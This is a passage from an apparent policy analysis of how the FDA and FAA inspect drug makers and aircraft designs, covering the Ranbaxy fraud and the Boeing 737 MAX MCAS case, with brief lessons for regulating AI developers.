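Correcting this one patient's readings would lower the average fall only from 10.0 to 9.88 points. To add 3 points to the average, the coordinator would have to alter 25 patients' readings by 12 points each. An inspector who compared ten randomly chosen charts with their forms would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 25, but only a 10 percent chance of finding the altered patient if there were just one. Checking a sample therefore works quite well for detecting tampering large enough to change the trial's result.

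These checks assume that the chart records a real measurement. If the nurse wrote down 140 without measuring anything, the chart, form, dataset and table would all match, and the audit trail would show one entry on the correct day.

### When an inspection must precede approval

Section 704 does not require a visit before approval. It allows the FDA, where appropriate, to use records it has demanded to satisfy pre-approval inspection requirements. In practice, the FDA has to visit before approval when it decides that it cannot resolve its questions about a plant or a study another way.

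The alternatives to inspecting a plant in person include records, live video and information from foreign regulators. Eglovitch reported that PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies, had called on the FDA to publish a manual on how it decides when an inspection is necessary. In Executive Order 14293 of May 2025, President Trump told the agency to review when plant inspections are necessary and to limit them to what is needed to ensure compliance. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks this may lead to fewer visits when a company moves or adds production in the United States. The FDA's study-integrity office uses both inspections and remote assessments to check study data in applications, according to FDA slides (2026).

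In the late 1980s, several makers of generic drugs fabricated data and bribed FDA officials. In response, the agency began to require large trial batches, an inspection and tests by an independent company before it would approve a generic, according to Eban (2013) in *Dirty medicine*. Even so, Gary Buehler, a former head of the FDA's generics office, told Eban that the system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant".

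### Eight years to penalise Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, then India's largest drugmaker, sold generics in the United States under this system. Its American subsidiary admitted to giving the FDA false dates for stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its quality. A company might test samples from one batch after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months to see how quickly the drug breaks down. Ranbaxy ran some tests on the same day or within a few days of each other when they should have been months apart, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. Tests that close together show almost nothing about how a drug changes over a year. The company also refrigerated samples before testing them without telling the FDA. The government also found that Ranbaxy had submitted data for which no test samples existed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent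 Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

The case began with another regulator's visit to a contractor. In 2004 the World Health Organization inspected Vimta, an Indian laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs, and found identical results for different patients. Many of the patients did not seem to exist, according to a book extract in The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019). (Vimta told Eban that it had carried out the studies as required and had not known that Ranbaxy would submit them abroad.)

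Ranbaxy's head of research asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer on his staff, to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators. Later that year, the head of research told board members in a presentation that the data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries contained fabricated elements. Eban obtained internal documents, but these allegations go well beyond what the company later admitted in court.

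FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004 and found no problems. Thakur resigned the following April and wrote to the FDA in August 2005. By October, officials were asking for urgent inspections, though the agency later gave the company almost three months' notice. The officials advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because their informant had said that Ranbaxy fabricated papers overnight.

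The inspectors still found many problems in February 2006. Staff routinely threw away raw data, and storage chambers were full of drug samples with no logbook to identify them. The FDA tested samples of an acne drug and found that it degraded long before its expiry date. Ranbaxy had moved production to the plant from another site since the earlier visit, so the two inspections aren't directly comparable, but the second team had the advantage of knowing where to look. A company that could forge papers overnight would have little trouble meeting a 15-day deadline for records, but it would have found it much harder to falsify the results of the FDA's own laboratory tests.

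Enforcement took years:

- June 2006: the FDA sent a warning letter and stopped considering new applications for drugs from Paonta Sahib.
- February 2007: criminal investigators searched the company's American headquarters.
- September 2008: the FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first wrote.
- February 2009: the FDA put Paonta Sahib under its Application Integrity Policy, which made the company prove that its data were honest before the agency would approve products from the plant.
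- January 2012: Ranbaxy agreed to outside audits and a separate office for data reliability, under a decree that a court could enforce.
- May 2013: the American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, almost eight years after Thakur's first letter.

Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur, the whistleblower, received about $48.6 million of the civil settlement. Prosecutors did not charge any executives. The FDA told Eban that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

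Ranbaxy and its consultants held some of that evidence. In its plea, the company acknowledged that consultants had told it about manufacturing violations in 2003 and 2005. It also refused to give the FDA the audits done by another firm, Parexel, calling them confidential. In July 2008, prosecutors asked a court to order Ranbaxy to hand them over.

### Data that were false from the start

Contract laboratories remain a weak point. Many test bioequivalence, that is, whether a generic delivers the same amount of drug to the body, at the same rate, as the original product. The FDA lists six such firms, five in India and one in Houston, for which it issued notices about data integrity between 2011 and 2025.

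The latest example is Raptim Research, a laboratory near Mumbai. In March 2025 the FDA announced that Raptim had "created and caused the submission of falsified in vitro data" (data from tests outside the body). It based this finding on inspections between 2019 and 2023, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Finds Significant Bioequivalence Concerns in Raptim Studies*. The FDA had told Raptim in 2024 that it suspected data from several skin donors were falsified, according to Citeline's *US FDA Finds ‘Significant’ Data Integrity Breaches In CRO Raptim Studies*. At least 15 months passed between the last inspection and the public notice, and during that time both approved drugs and pending applications relied on Raptim's work.

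Deception can happen before anyone makes a record. In 2016 the FDA told drug companies to repeat studies by Semler Research in Bangalore after finding that the laboratory had manipulated samples from study participants, according to Citeline's *CRO Inspection Fall-Out*. If a technician swaps two tubes of blood before the analysis, the instrument correctly measures the wrong blood, and every later document matches its genuine log. An audit trail can prove when someone entered a number and whether anyone changed it afterwards, but not that the blood came from the right person. An AI developer's training logs would have the same kind of limit.

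People absorb drugs differently, so results that vary too little between patients can be a sign of invented data. Citeline's *US FDA’s Cavazzoni To Manufacturers* reported that Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug centre, advised companies to look for drug-level profiles that are "too similar, or the same as the next one". Kathy Spreen, a Ranbaxy executive, had become suspicious in 2004 when the blood-level curves for two of the company's generics matched those of the brand-name drugs almost perfectly. She asked colleagues in India for the underlying data and never received them. If a more careful forger added random variation, an inspector would need evidence from outside the laboratory, such as the patients themselves or samples stored elsewhere.

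The FDA told companies to repeat Raptim's in vitro studies at a different laboratory and gave generic drug applicants 30 days to respond, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO*. It did not rely on a further search of the files.

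## How the FAA inspects and tests an aircraft design before certifying it

A company that asks the FAA to certify a new aircraft design must let the agency carry out any inspections, ground tests and flight tests it needs to decide whether the design complies with the applicable rules. This duty comes from a federal regulation, 14 CFR 21.33, whose current wording is in eCFR's *Inspection and tests*.

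### What an applicant must allow

Congress closed five kinds of data to FDA inspectors. The FAA regulation has no such list, but it allows only inspections and tests that are necessary to determine compliance. An FAA inspector can ask to see how workers bond a wing panel, because the rules cover the strength of the wing, but could not use this regulation to read the company's sales forecasts. The scope of the power therefore depends on the requirements, so an AI law that borrowed this wording without setting any requirements for training or security would let its inspectors examine very little.

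Before the FAA arrives, the company must carry out every inspection and test needed to determine that the design complies, that the materials and parts match the specifications and drawings, and that workers built the article by the specified processes. It may not present an article for an FAA test until it has shown that the article matches the design, and it may not change the article between that point and the test. Otherwise, a company could show inspectors one wing and then test a stronger one. The FAA can waive these two restrictions, but not the company's duty to do its own checks.

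Section 21.33 covers inspections and tests, and does not mention records. The FAA gets most of its documents because the company has to prove that its design meets the requirements. Under eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, an applicant must show that it meets every requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement that it has complied. It must submit the design, test reports and calculations. A company that holds back a stress calculation hasn't shown that the part is strong enough, so it can't get the certificate. Salvador's phrase "broad powers of inspection and information access" describes this arrangement fairly well, provided that the company has applied for FAA approval.

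### Agreeing what the design must meet

FAA staff follow Order 8110.4C, *Type Certification* (current edition 2023). The order covers the whole project, from the first briefing to the reports staff write after certification.

Early on, the FAA sets the certification basis, normally the rules in force on the day the company applied, and the company agrees to it. An application for an airliner is valid for five years, and most others are valid for three. If certification takes longer, the company must reapply under the current rules or accept the rules from a later date. Once both agree on the basis, the FAA does not impose new policy on the project unless it needs to correct an unsafe feature that it has already ordered other companies to fix.

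When a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover adequately, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design alone. FAA engineers draft them with the applicant, and the agency usually publishes them for comment. For example, when manufacturers began to use composites for the main structure of small aeroplanes in the 1980s, the FAA needed special conditions until it added suitable standards to the general rules in 1993. The agency can also write a full set of criteria for a kind of aircraft that has no standards of its own, such as an airship.

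A special condition has to provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. The FAA may not use one to tighten the rules for an ordinary feature. This works in aviation because decades of rulemaking have already established how safe an aircraft should be. An AI regulator would find nearly every feature novel and would have no established level of safety to match, so it would first have to decide how safe an AI system should be.

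The FAA can also accept a design that breaks the letter of a rule if it finds that the design makes up for this in another way and provides an equivalent level of safety. It explains each finding in a public memorandum, although the supporting papers may contain company secrets. A company can also petition for an exemption through a public process.

The applicant then completes its certification plan, which sets out how it will show compliance with each requirement and lists the articles it will test. The FAA learns from the plan what evidence it will receive, while it can still ask for better evidence. If the plan suggests that the applicant does not understand how much work certification involves, FAA staff should reject the application.

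### One requirement, from rule to finding

The emergency lighting rule, 14 CFR 25.812, shows how these steps fit together. An airliner must have emergency lights that are independent of the main lighting, according to FAA's *Emergency lighting* (1984). The energy supply must keep each emergency light at the required level for at least ten minutes "at the critical ambient conditions after emergency landing", as reprinted by LegalFix. A self-contained light on an escape slide must provide 0.03 foot-candles, roughly the light of a full moon, where a passenger would first touch the ground, even if part of the landing gear has collapsed.

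Suppose a manufacturer designs a slide light that draws 0.5 amperes from its own battery. The drawing specifies a 0.2 ampere-hour battery, which would run the light for 24 minutes in a warm hangar. In severe cold, the battery delivers only 40 percent of its charge, or 0.08 ampere-hours, so the light goes out after 9.6 minutes, 24 seconds short of the required 10 minutes. Only a cold test would reveal this failure.

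The company first writes a test plan, which might draw on SAE International's *ARP503H Emergency Evacuation Illumination* (2025), a set of industry criteria for emergency lights and their power supplies. The FAA requires the plan to include a step-by-step procedure with defined pass and fail criteria, and a description of how the company will calibrate its equipment. Here the plan might have technicians chill the light and its battery, switch the light on and take a reading every minute. The light passes if every reading for ten minutes is at least 0.03 foot-candles. An FAA engineer has to approve the plan before the test, and would object to a test at room temperature. Approving the criteria in advance prevents the company from choosing an easier standard after seeing the results.

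Next, someone in a responsible position in the company's manufacturing organisation must sign a statement of conformity, declaring that the light to be tested matches the drawing. An FAA manufacturing inspector then carries out a conformity inspection to check whether the statement is true. If the workshop had run out of the standard battery and fitted one that holds 0.25 ampere-hours, that battery would deliver 0.1 ampere-hours in the cold and run the light for 12 minutes. The light would pass its test, but every aircraft built to the drawing would carry a light that would fail it.

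The inspector notices that the battery's part number doesn't match the drawing and records a discrepancy. The light would fail the test with the correct battery, so the company changes the drawing to specify the larger one. The test light now matches the design. The conformity inspection has established which design the test result will apply to, but it hasn't measured how long the light lasts.

An FAA engineer, or a substitute the FAA has authorised, then witnesses the test. The witness checks that the technicians follow the approved plan and that the readings look valid. In a long test, the witness may watch only the most critical parts and examine the tested item afterwards. The light lasts 12 minutes, and the witness signs a record of the results. The company still writes a report, but the FAA also has the witness's first-hand account.

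The lights also have to work as part of the cabin, so engineers make a separate compliance inspection, which checks the interior against the regulations. A conformity inspection checks only whether an article matches its drawing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires letters on exit signs to be at least one and a half inches high in all but the smallest cabins, so a sign with letters of one and a quarter inches could match its drawing and still break the rule.

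Finally, the company submits a report that presents the evidence and explains why it shows compliance. The FAA engineer reviews the report and finds that the slide light meets the ten-minute requirement. This requirement is one sentence in one of the many rules an airliner must meet.

### Checking software

Manufacturing inspectors use the same method for software. The FAA gives them a list of questions, including whether the company has the right version of the source code and has dealt with its recorded software problems. They check that the company compiled the program from the released source code by approved procedures. They also check that the correct program has loaded, for example by using a checksum. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if the file changes.

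An AI regulator could copy these checks more directly than any other part of FAA practice. Officials could use a checksum, or a more secure version of one, to confirm that the model a developer releases is the same file they tested, but they couldn't use it to find out what data went into the model. For aircraft software, inspectors can follow the records back from the program to the source code that engineers wrote and reviewed. A trained model's weights have no such source code, so inspectors would have to follow the records of the training run.

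### Flight tests and the final decision

The company flight-tests the aircraft before the FAA does. Before the official flight tests, it must show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, has passed its ground tests and matches the design. It must also give the FAA a report on its own flights. FAA staff choose which of the reported results to repeat as a check on the whole report. A few tests are impractical to repeat, such as one that pushes the brakes to their maximum energy, so FAA staff may take part when the company first does them.

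The agency then issues a type inspection authorisation, the document that permits the official inspections and flights. An inspector examines the aircraft, watches staff weigh it and checks that the scales are accurate. After this inspection, the company should not work on the aircraft unless the inspector agrees. Normally the company's pilot is in command during the test flights, with an FAA pilot on board. The FAA uses the official flights to check the company's figures and to give its pilots a direct sense of how the aircraft handles, which they could not get from a table of numbers.

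The company must also fly the aircraft long enough to show that it is reliable. According to the eCFR, the minimum is 150 hours for most aircraft and 300 hours for those with turbine engines of a type that no certified aircraft has used before.

According to the FAA, the results of a company's research and development flights are not part of certification. If a prototype performed badly and engineers changed the design, the FAA might never see the original result. This may not matter much when the FAA can test the final aircraft against rules that describe what it must do. It would matter more for an AI model, because a developer might see a dangerous behaviour at an early checkpoint and train until its tests no longer detected it. A regulator that saw only the final tests would not know to look for that behaviour.

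Before issuing the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets every requirement in the certification basis, or makes up for any it misses. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for the category in which the company wants to certify it. The agency can therefore refuse a design that satisfies every written rule if it has an unsafe feature. If the FAA makes both findings, the company is entitled to its certificate.

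FAA staff must complete a report on the official inspections and tests within 90 days. It lists, in date order, every change to the prototype during the test programme. Staff mark each change as the company's own choice or as required by the FAA because a test had shown a failure. The list therefore gives some idea of what the official tests caught on that project.

### How much the FAA checks itself

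The company must check every test article in full, but the FAA acknowledges that heavy workloads limit its own staff to "a small fraction of the whole". FAA engineers pick out the features and components critical to a test result and ask inspectors to look at those. For the slide light, they would choose the battery and the lamp over the paint on the casing.

It leaves many of the remaining findings to designees, private persons whom it authorises to act on its behalf, who may be the manufacturer's own employees. Before the testing starts, FAA staff sort the findings into three groups:

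- The FAA makes the finding itself, because it is critical to safety, involves a new standard or would be too risky to leave to others.
- A designee makes the finding, and FAA staff may review it.
- A designee makes the finding, and the FAA plans to accept it without review.

The company learns which findings the FAA has reserved for itself, but staff are not supposed to tell the company or its designees which of the other findings they plan to review. The FAA's stated reason is that this is internal planning. It also warns that staff may review a finding they had planned to accept if they see problems elsewhere in the project. The effect is a little like that of an unannounced inspection, because a designee who doesn't know which reports the FAA will read has a reason to do all of them properly.

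How much FAA inspectors check depends on the company's experience and track record. They may verify several of an inexperienced applicant's inspections in person before relying on its staff. If a company's quality system has proved acceptable in the past, they may check only a sample of parts and records. The sampling method should follow a recognised national standard with a confidence level of at least 90 percent.

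The number of parts an inspector must check depends on the defect rate she wants to detect. If one part in ten in a large batch is defective, checking 22 parts at random gives her a 90 percent chance of finding at least one bad part. If only one in a hundred is defective, she has to check 230 for the same chance. The confidence level alone therefore doesn't determine how thorough a check is. When inspectors find a discrepancy, they can ask the company to inspect the whole article again.

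This approach sends the FAA's limited number of inspectors where they are likely to find the most problems, but it depends on the agency's judgement of whom to trust and what is critical. If a company describes a part as less important than it is, the agency may never review it. A mistake of this kind later had serious consequences in Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Before the application and after the certificate

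The FDA can inspect a drug plant whether or not the company has an application pending. The FAA's Section 21.33 applies to "each applicant", so it gives inspectors no right to examine a design before the company applies. At that stage, the FAA encourages the company to describe the project in a briefing.

Section 21.33 covers only applicants, but in aviation this limit does the public little harm. A company needs the FAA's approval for both the design and its production before it can manufacture the aircraft, so anyone who wants to sell a new airliner has to apply. With certain exceptions, the company also needs an experimental certificate before its first development flights. An AI developer, however, can train a powerful model and use it internally without anyone's permission. A rule modeled on section 21.33 would not apply to that developer unless the law also required an application before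 training, as Salvador's scheme would.

Once production begins, the FAA's power looks more like the FDA's. A production certificate holder must let the FAA inspect its quality system, facilities, technical data and products, and witness any tests (14 CFR 21.140, as of February 2026, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Inspections and tests*). This duty lasts as long as the company holds the certificate, but again covers only what is necessary to determine compliance.

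The rule also covers inspections and tests at suppliers. If another firm makes the battery for the slide light, FAA inspectors can inspect the battery at that firm's factory. Without this provision, an aircraft maker could avoid inspection of much of its work by buying parts from other firms. An AI law would need a similar provision for developers that rent computing from a cloud company or buy training data from contractors.

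Manufacturers do most of the routine checking themselves, through their own quality systems. These must include procedures for controlling design changes, checking suppliers' parts and testing finished aircraft, according to the eCFR. Companies must also report certain failures, such as a fire caused by a faulty system, within 24 hours of determining that the failure has occurred. This duty therefore relies on the company's own judgement in a way that an inspection does not.

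### The cost of checking twice

Manufacturers object most strongly to conformity inspections, because the FAA repeats a check that the company has already made. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association and the Aerospace Industries Association argue in *Conformity Inspections for Type Certification Programs* that the FAA should accept a configuration management system, in which the company's software tracks the exact version of every part in a test article. The FAA would approve the system and would no longer have to verify individual parts. They point out that European and Canadian regulators already accept this.

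The associations rely on a 2013 report on the rules for smaller aeroplanes by a committee of industry and FAA representatives. The committee's working group agreed unanimously that the FAA's conformity process was the "number one cost driver in certification". The associations estimate that each applicant could save the work of two to eight full-time staff. They put the travel savings at $40,000 a year in quiet periods and up to $200,000 a month at the peak of a project. Waiting for an inspection can also delay a project, which may cost more than $100,000 a day even for a small aeroplane.

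The estimates come from the industry that would save the money, and they don't cover airliners. The committee's ranking is more persuasive because the FAA took part. But GAMA & AIA don't report how often FAA inspectors find a mismatch that the company's inspectors missed. If that almost never happens, the second check probably wastes money. If it happens in one test in fifty, some test results for every new aircraft could come from articles that differ from what the company will build.

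The FAA gives several reasons for keeping the inspections. Its engineers need to know that a test article represents the design, because otherwise they can't judge whether the flight data are valid. Its manufacturing staff need the inspections to decide whether the company can produce the aircraft consistently. The agency also insists on retaining discretion to make any inspections it needs to determine compliance, even where the applicant has helped write the inspection plan.

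The associations' argument has some legal basis. Section 21.33 requires the company to allow inspections but does not require the FAA to conduct them. The requirement for a successful FAA conformity inspection before a certification test comes from Order 8110.4C, which the agency can change without amending the regulation. A legislature that wanted officials to verify every large training run would therefore have to require the regulator to do so, as well as give it the power.

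The FAA has made some concessions to the industry. It may not require a separate inspection of a part it has already approved for production. It also prefers a streamlined process for companies that plan their inspections early. Under an agreed plan, one of the company's designees can request a conformity inspection and another can carry it out, with no prior review by FAA engineers. In those cases, another employee of the same company may perform the FAA's second check.

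## What the FAA was not told about the 737 MAX, and how the rules changed

The FAA relies largely on manufacturers to tell it which parts of a design are new or critical to safety, and so which parts it should check itself. While the FAA was certifying Boeing's 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and the officials assessing its safety didn't know. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Several official bodies later reconstructed who knew what and when, so the case is a good test of whether a broad power to inspect is enough.

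### How Boeing's employees come to act for the FAA

The FAA delegates certification work to large manufacturers through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a unit inside the company to approve documents and determine that parts of a design meet the rules. The company still pays the unit's members, but they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first when they do this work.

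The case for delegation rests on expertise and staffing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, said in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that regulators commonly delegate work because this gives them a pool of specialists. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and it assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. To take all the work back, the FAA would have had to enlarge that office many times over and compete with Boeing for the same engineers.

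Supporters of delegation can also point to American aviation's safety record. The panel's chairman gave the certification process much of the credit for that record, and the panel concluded that heavy delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays properly involved.

Employees may find it hard to say no to the company that pays them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated staff who answered perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also made it awkward to consult the FAA. According to the panel, members of the unit had to try to settle difficult questions inside the company before consulting the FAA, and had to write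 a summary for the unit after any conversation with an FAA engineer.

### How the software gained power

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them in a different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Without any command from the pilots, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

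The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on readings from only one of them on each flight. A version Boeing had built for a military tanker used at least two sensors, and could move the stabiliser only once per activation.

In the original design for the MAX, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing's test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

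The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so a single false activation would have stopped by itself after 2.2 seconds under the old limit but could continue for more than nine seconds under the new one. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, before the stabiliser had moved more than 1.1 degrees, and that they could easily correct the movement.

FAA guidance encouraged the assumption by often allowing one second to recognise a fault and three to react. But the guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the figures, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

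Boeing had contrary evidence from November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". House investigators found that Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never gave it to the FAA. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor set it off more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea.

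### What Boeing told which officials

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, and the dispute is about what it emphasised. Its lawyer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name and called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had done so in some of the information it supplied. In June 2013, however, Boeing employees agreed to use the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

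The committee's staff concede that the description was technically accurate. But it made MCAS look like a small change to something familiar, and FAA engineers didn't review it in detail.

The redesign made this much more serious. Two senior managers approved it at about 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11.16 that morning, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote to an FAA official asking for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the official agreed. The House investigators couldn't establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote.

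Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's inspector general, compiled a timeline of the certification. Press accounts of it, The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* and Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), show how unevenly the FAA's own staff understood the change:

| FAA staff | Did they know of the redesign? | What they did |
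|---|---|---|
| Flight-test pilots | Yes | Flew the aircraft in the last months of certification |
| Engineer reviewing the safety assessment | Not of the increase in power | Recommended letting Boeing approve the assessment |
| Official responsible for pilot training | No | Agreed to remove MCAS from the manual |

Boeing says in its defence that it told the FAA about the wider operating range on numerous occasions, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The table is consistent with that. The inspector general criticised communication within the FAA as well as between the agency and Boeing.

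The criminal case concerned Boeing's dealings with the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements. In January 2021 Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but postpone the case while the company meets certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about when MCAS could operate, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. According to the agreed facts, the two pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed and did not correct the FAA's understanding. The House investigators found that in January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the tables that compare the MAX with the older 737.

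A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022, so Boeing's admission doesn't settle what any individual intended. A judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025 at the prosecutors' request.

### How the safety assessment missed the change

A safety assessment lists the ways a system can fail and rates how severe each failure would be. More severe failures are required to be less likely. Boeing worked out its ratings for MCAS, and the assumptions behind them, in internal documents, and the FAA received only a summary. By the time the summary arrived, the aircraft was ready for its official flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this much too late for the agency to influence the design.

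After the redesign, Boeing revised its hazard assessment and again noted that a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. It did not submit the revision to the FAA, according to The Columbian. A separate Boeing analysis rated an angle sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but so unlikely that the company found it acceptable. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document too.

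The assumptions matter because a rating can depend heavily on one of them. A failure rated "hazardous", the level just below catastrophic, could have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing reached that figure for MCAS partly by counting a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its operating range at the time. MCAS itself then needed a failure probability of only one in ten thousand:

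10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

Without the one-in-a-thousand factor, the system would have had to be a thousand times more reliable. The panel thought this factor was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in the calculation. An official who saw only the rating and the final probability would have had no reason to object.

The rest of the paperwork did not describe MCAS clearly either. The MAX was a revision of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and the Changed Product Rule requires a company to show compliance only for the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. Many of Boeing's documents were therefore revisions of older ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing never updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS.

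Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the work. By late 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the inspector general, though the panel puts the initial share at about 40 percent. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them.

The FAA at first reserved approval of the main safety assessments covering MCAS for itself. In December 2016 it accepted one of them and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected another because some information needed correcting, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March.

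### Whether the FAA lacked power, knowledge or control

The failure has three possible explanations, and each would call for a different remedy. If the FAA lacked the legal power to see the evidence, it needed stronger inspection rights. If it had that power but did not know what to ask for, Boeing needed to be required to disclose the evidence without being asked. If the FAA had delegated the checking to Boeing, it needed limits on delegation.

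The record suggests that the FAA already had enough power to examine MCAS properly. It could carry out any inspection or test it needed to determine compliance, and it could have kept every safety assessment for itself. It needed no new law when it began its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. Several of its engineers said this analysis gave them their first full picture of how the system worked.

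The evidence that the FAA didn't know what to ask for is much stronger. An engineer who doesn't know that a system has become four times as powerful has no reason to demand a new hazard assessment. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the inspector general found that the agency relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not list MCAS among them.

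The panel thought that engineers who knew the details would probably have required an issue paper, a formal record of a question that the FAA and the company must settle before certification. It thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots normally use to raise or lower the nose. The MAX project produced 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about MCAS.

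The FAA shares the blame for this. House investigators concluded that it "did not ask enough questions" about pilot training and technical design, and its test pilots had information that its engineers needed.

Delegation made matters worse, because the people who asked good questions about MCAS worked for Boeing. In December 2015 a Boeing authorised representative asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following year a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not pass them to the FAA. Another employee asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

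Still, the FAA seems to have lacked information about MCAS before it delegated the safety assessment. The FAA engineer recommended handing it over without knowing how powerful MCAS had become. If the FAA had kept the assessment, its staff would have been reading documents that didn't clearly describe the new version. The panel nevertheless believed that direct FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design. Its members had studied the certification records, but nobody can test their judgement. The FAA also had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, so it would have had to take them off other work.

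Much of what Boeing withheld was information it had no obligation to disclose. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information Boeing had provided, but no "noncompliances". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that Boeing did not have to disclose even the ten-second simulator test, though it called the company's silence inexcusable.

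An official who can only request information has to suspect that something exists before she can ask for it. A duty to disclose puts the burden on the company, which already knows what it has changed and what its tests found.

An AI regulator could easily run into the same problem. Suppose its inspectors may read any file at a frontier developer. In March the company files an accurate safety assessment of a model. In May it adds a round of reinforcement learning that lets the model work unsupervised for ten times as long. Unless the company has to report the extra training, the inspectors might keep relying on the outdated assessment despite their unlimited access.

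### A duty to tell, and limits on delegation

Congress imposed such a duty in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. A company that applies for or holds a type certificate for an airliner must now give the FAA safety-critical information, even where the agency has delegated the work. This includes:

- how any system works and can fail if it affects the aircraft's flight path or control without a command from the crew, as MCAS did;
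- any failure that the company expects or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic, which could cover a result like the ten-second simulator test;
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it, which was the reason for MCAS;
- the safety assessments for these systems.

The company must also report any new information or design change that would materially alter what it has already submitted. A violation can cost it up to $1 million. Delaying an airliner costs far more, so the threat of a withheld certificate is probably a stronger incentive to comply.

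A disclosure duty can still fail if the company decides what counts as dangerous. Boeing might have argued that a slow pilot response was unrealistic and that the failure was therefore not catastrophic. The first item on the list avoids much of this problem because it depends on what a system does, not on how severe the company thinks a failure would be. An AI law could similarly require developers to report every further round of training above a certain size, whether or not they think it makes the model more dangerous.

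The Act also limits delegation. When the failure of an airliner feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment. The four-second response time was one such assumption.

Even then, officials need to keep control of the tests. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. By that stage the FAA knew what to ask, and the two crashes had put the process under scrutiny.

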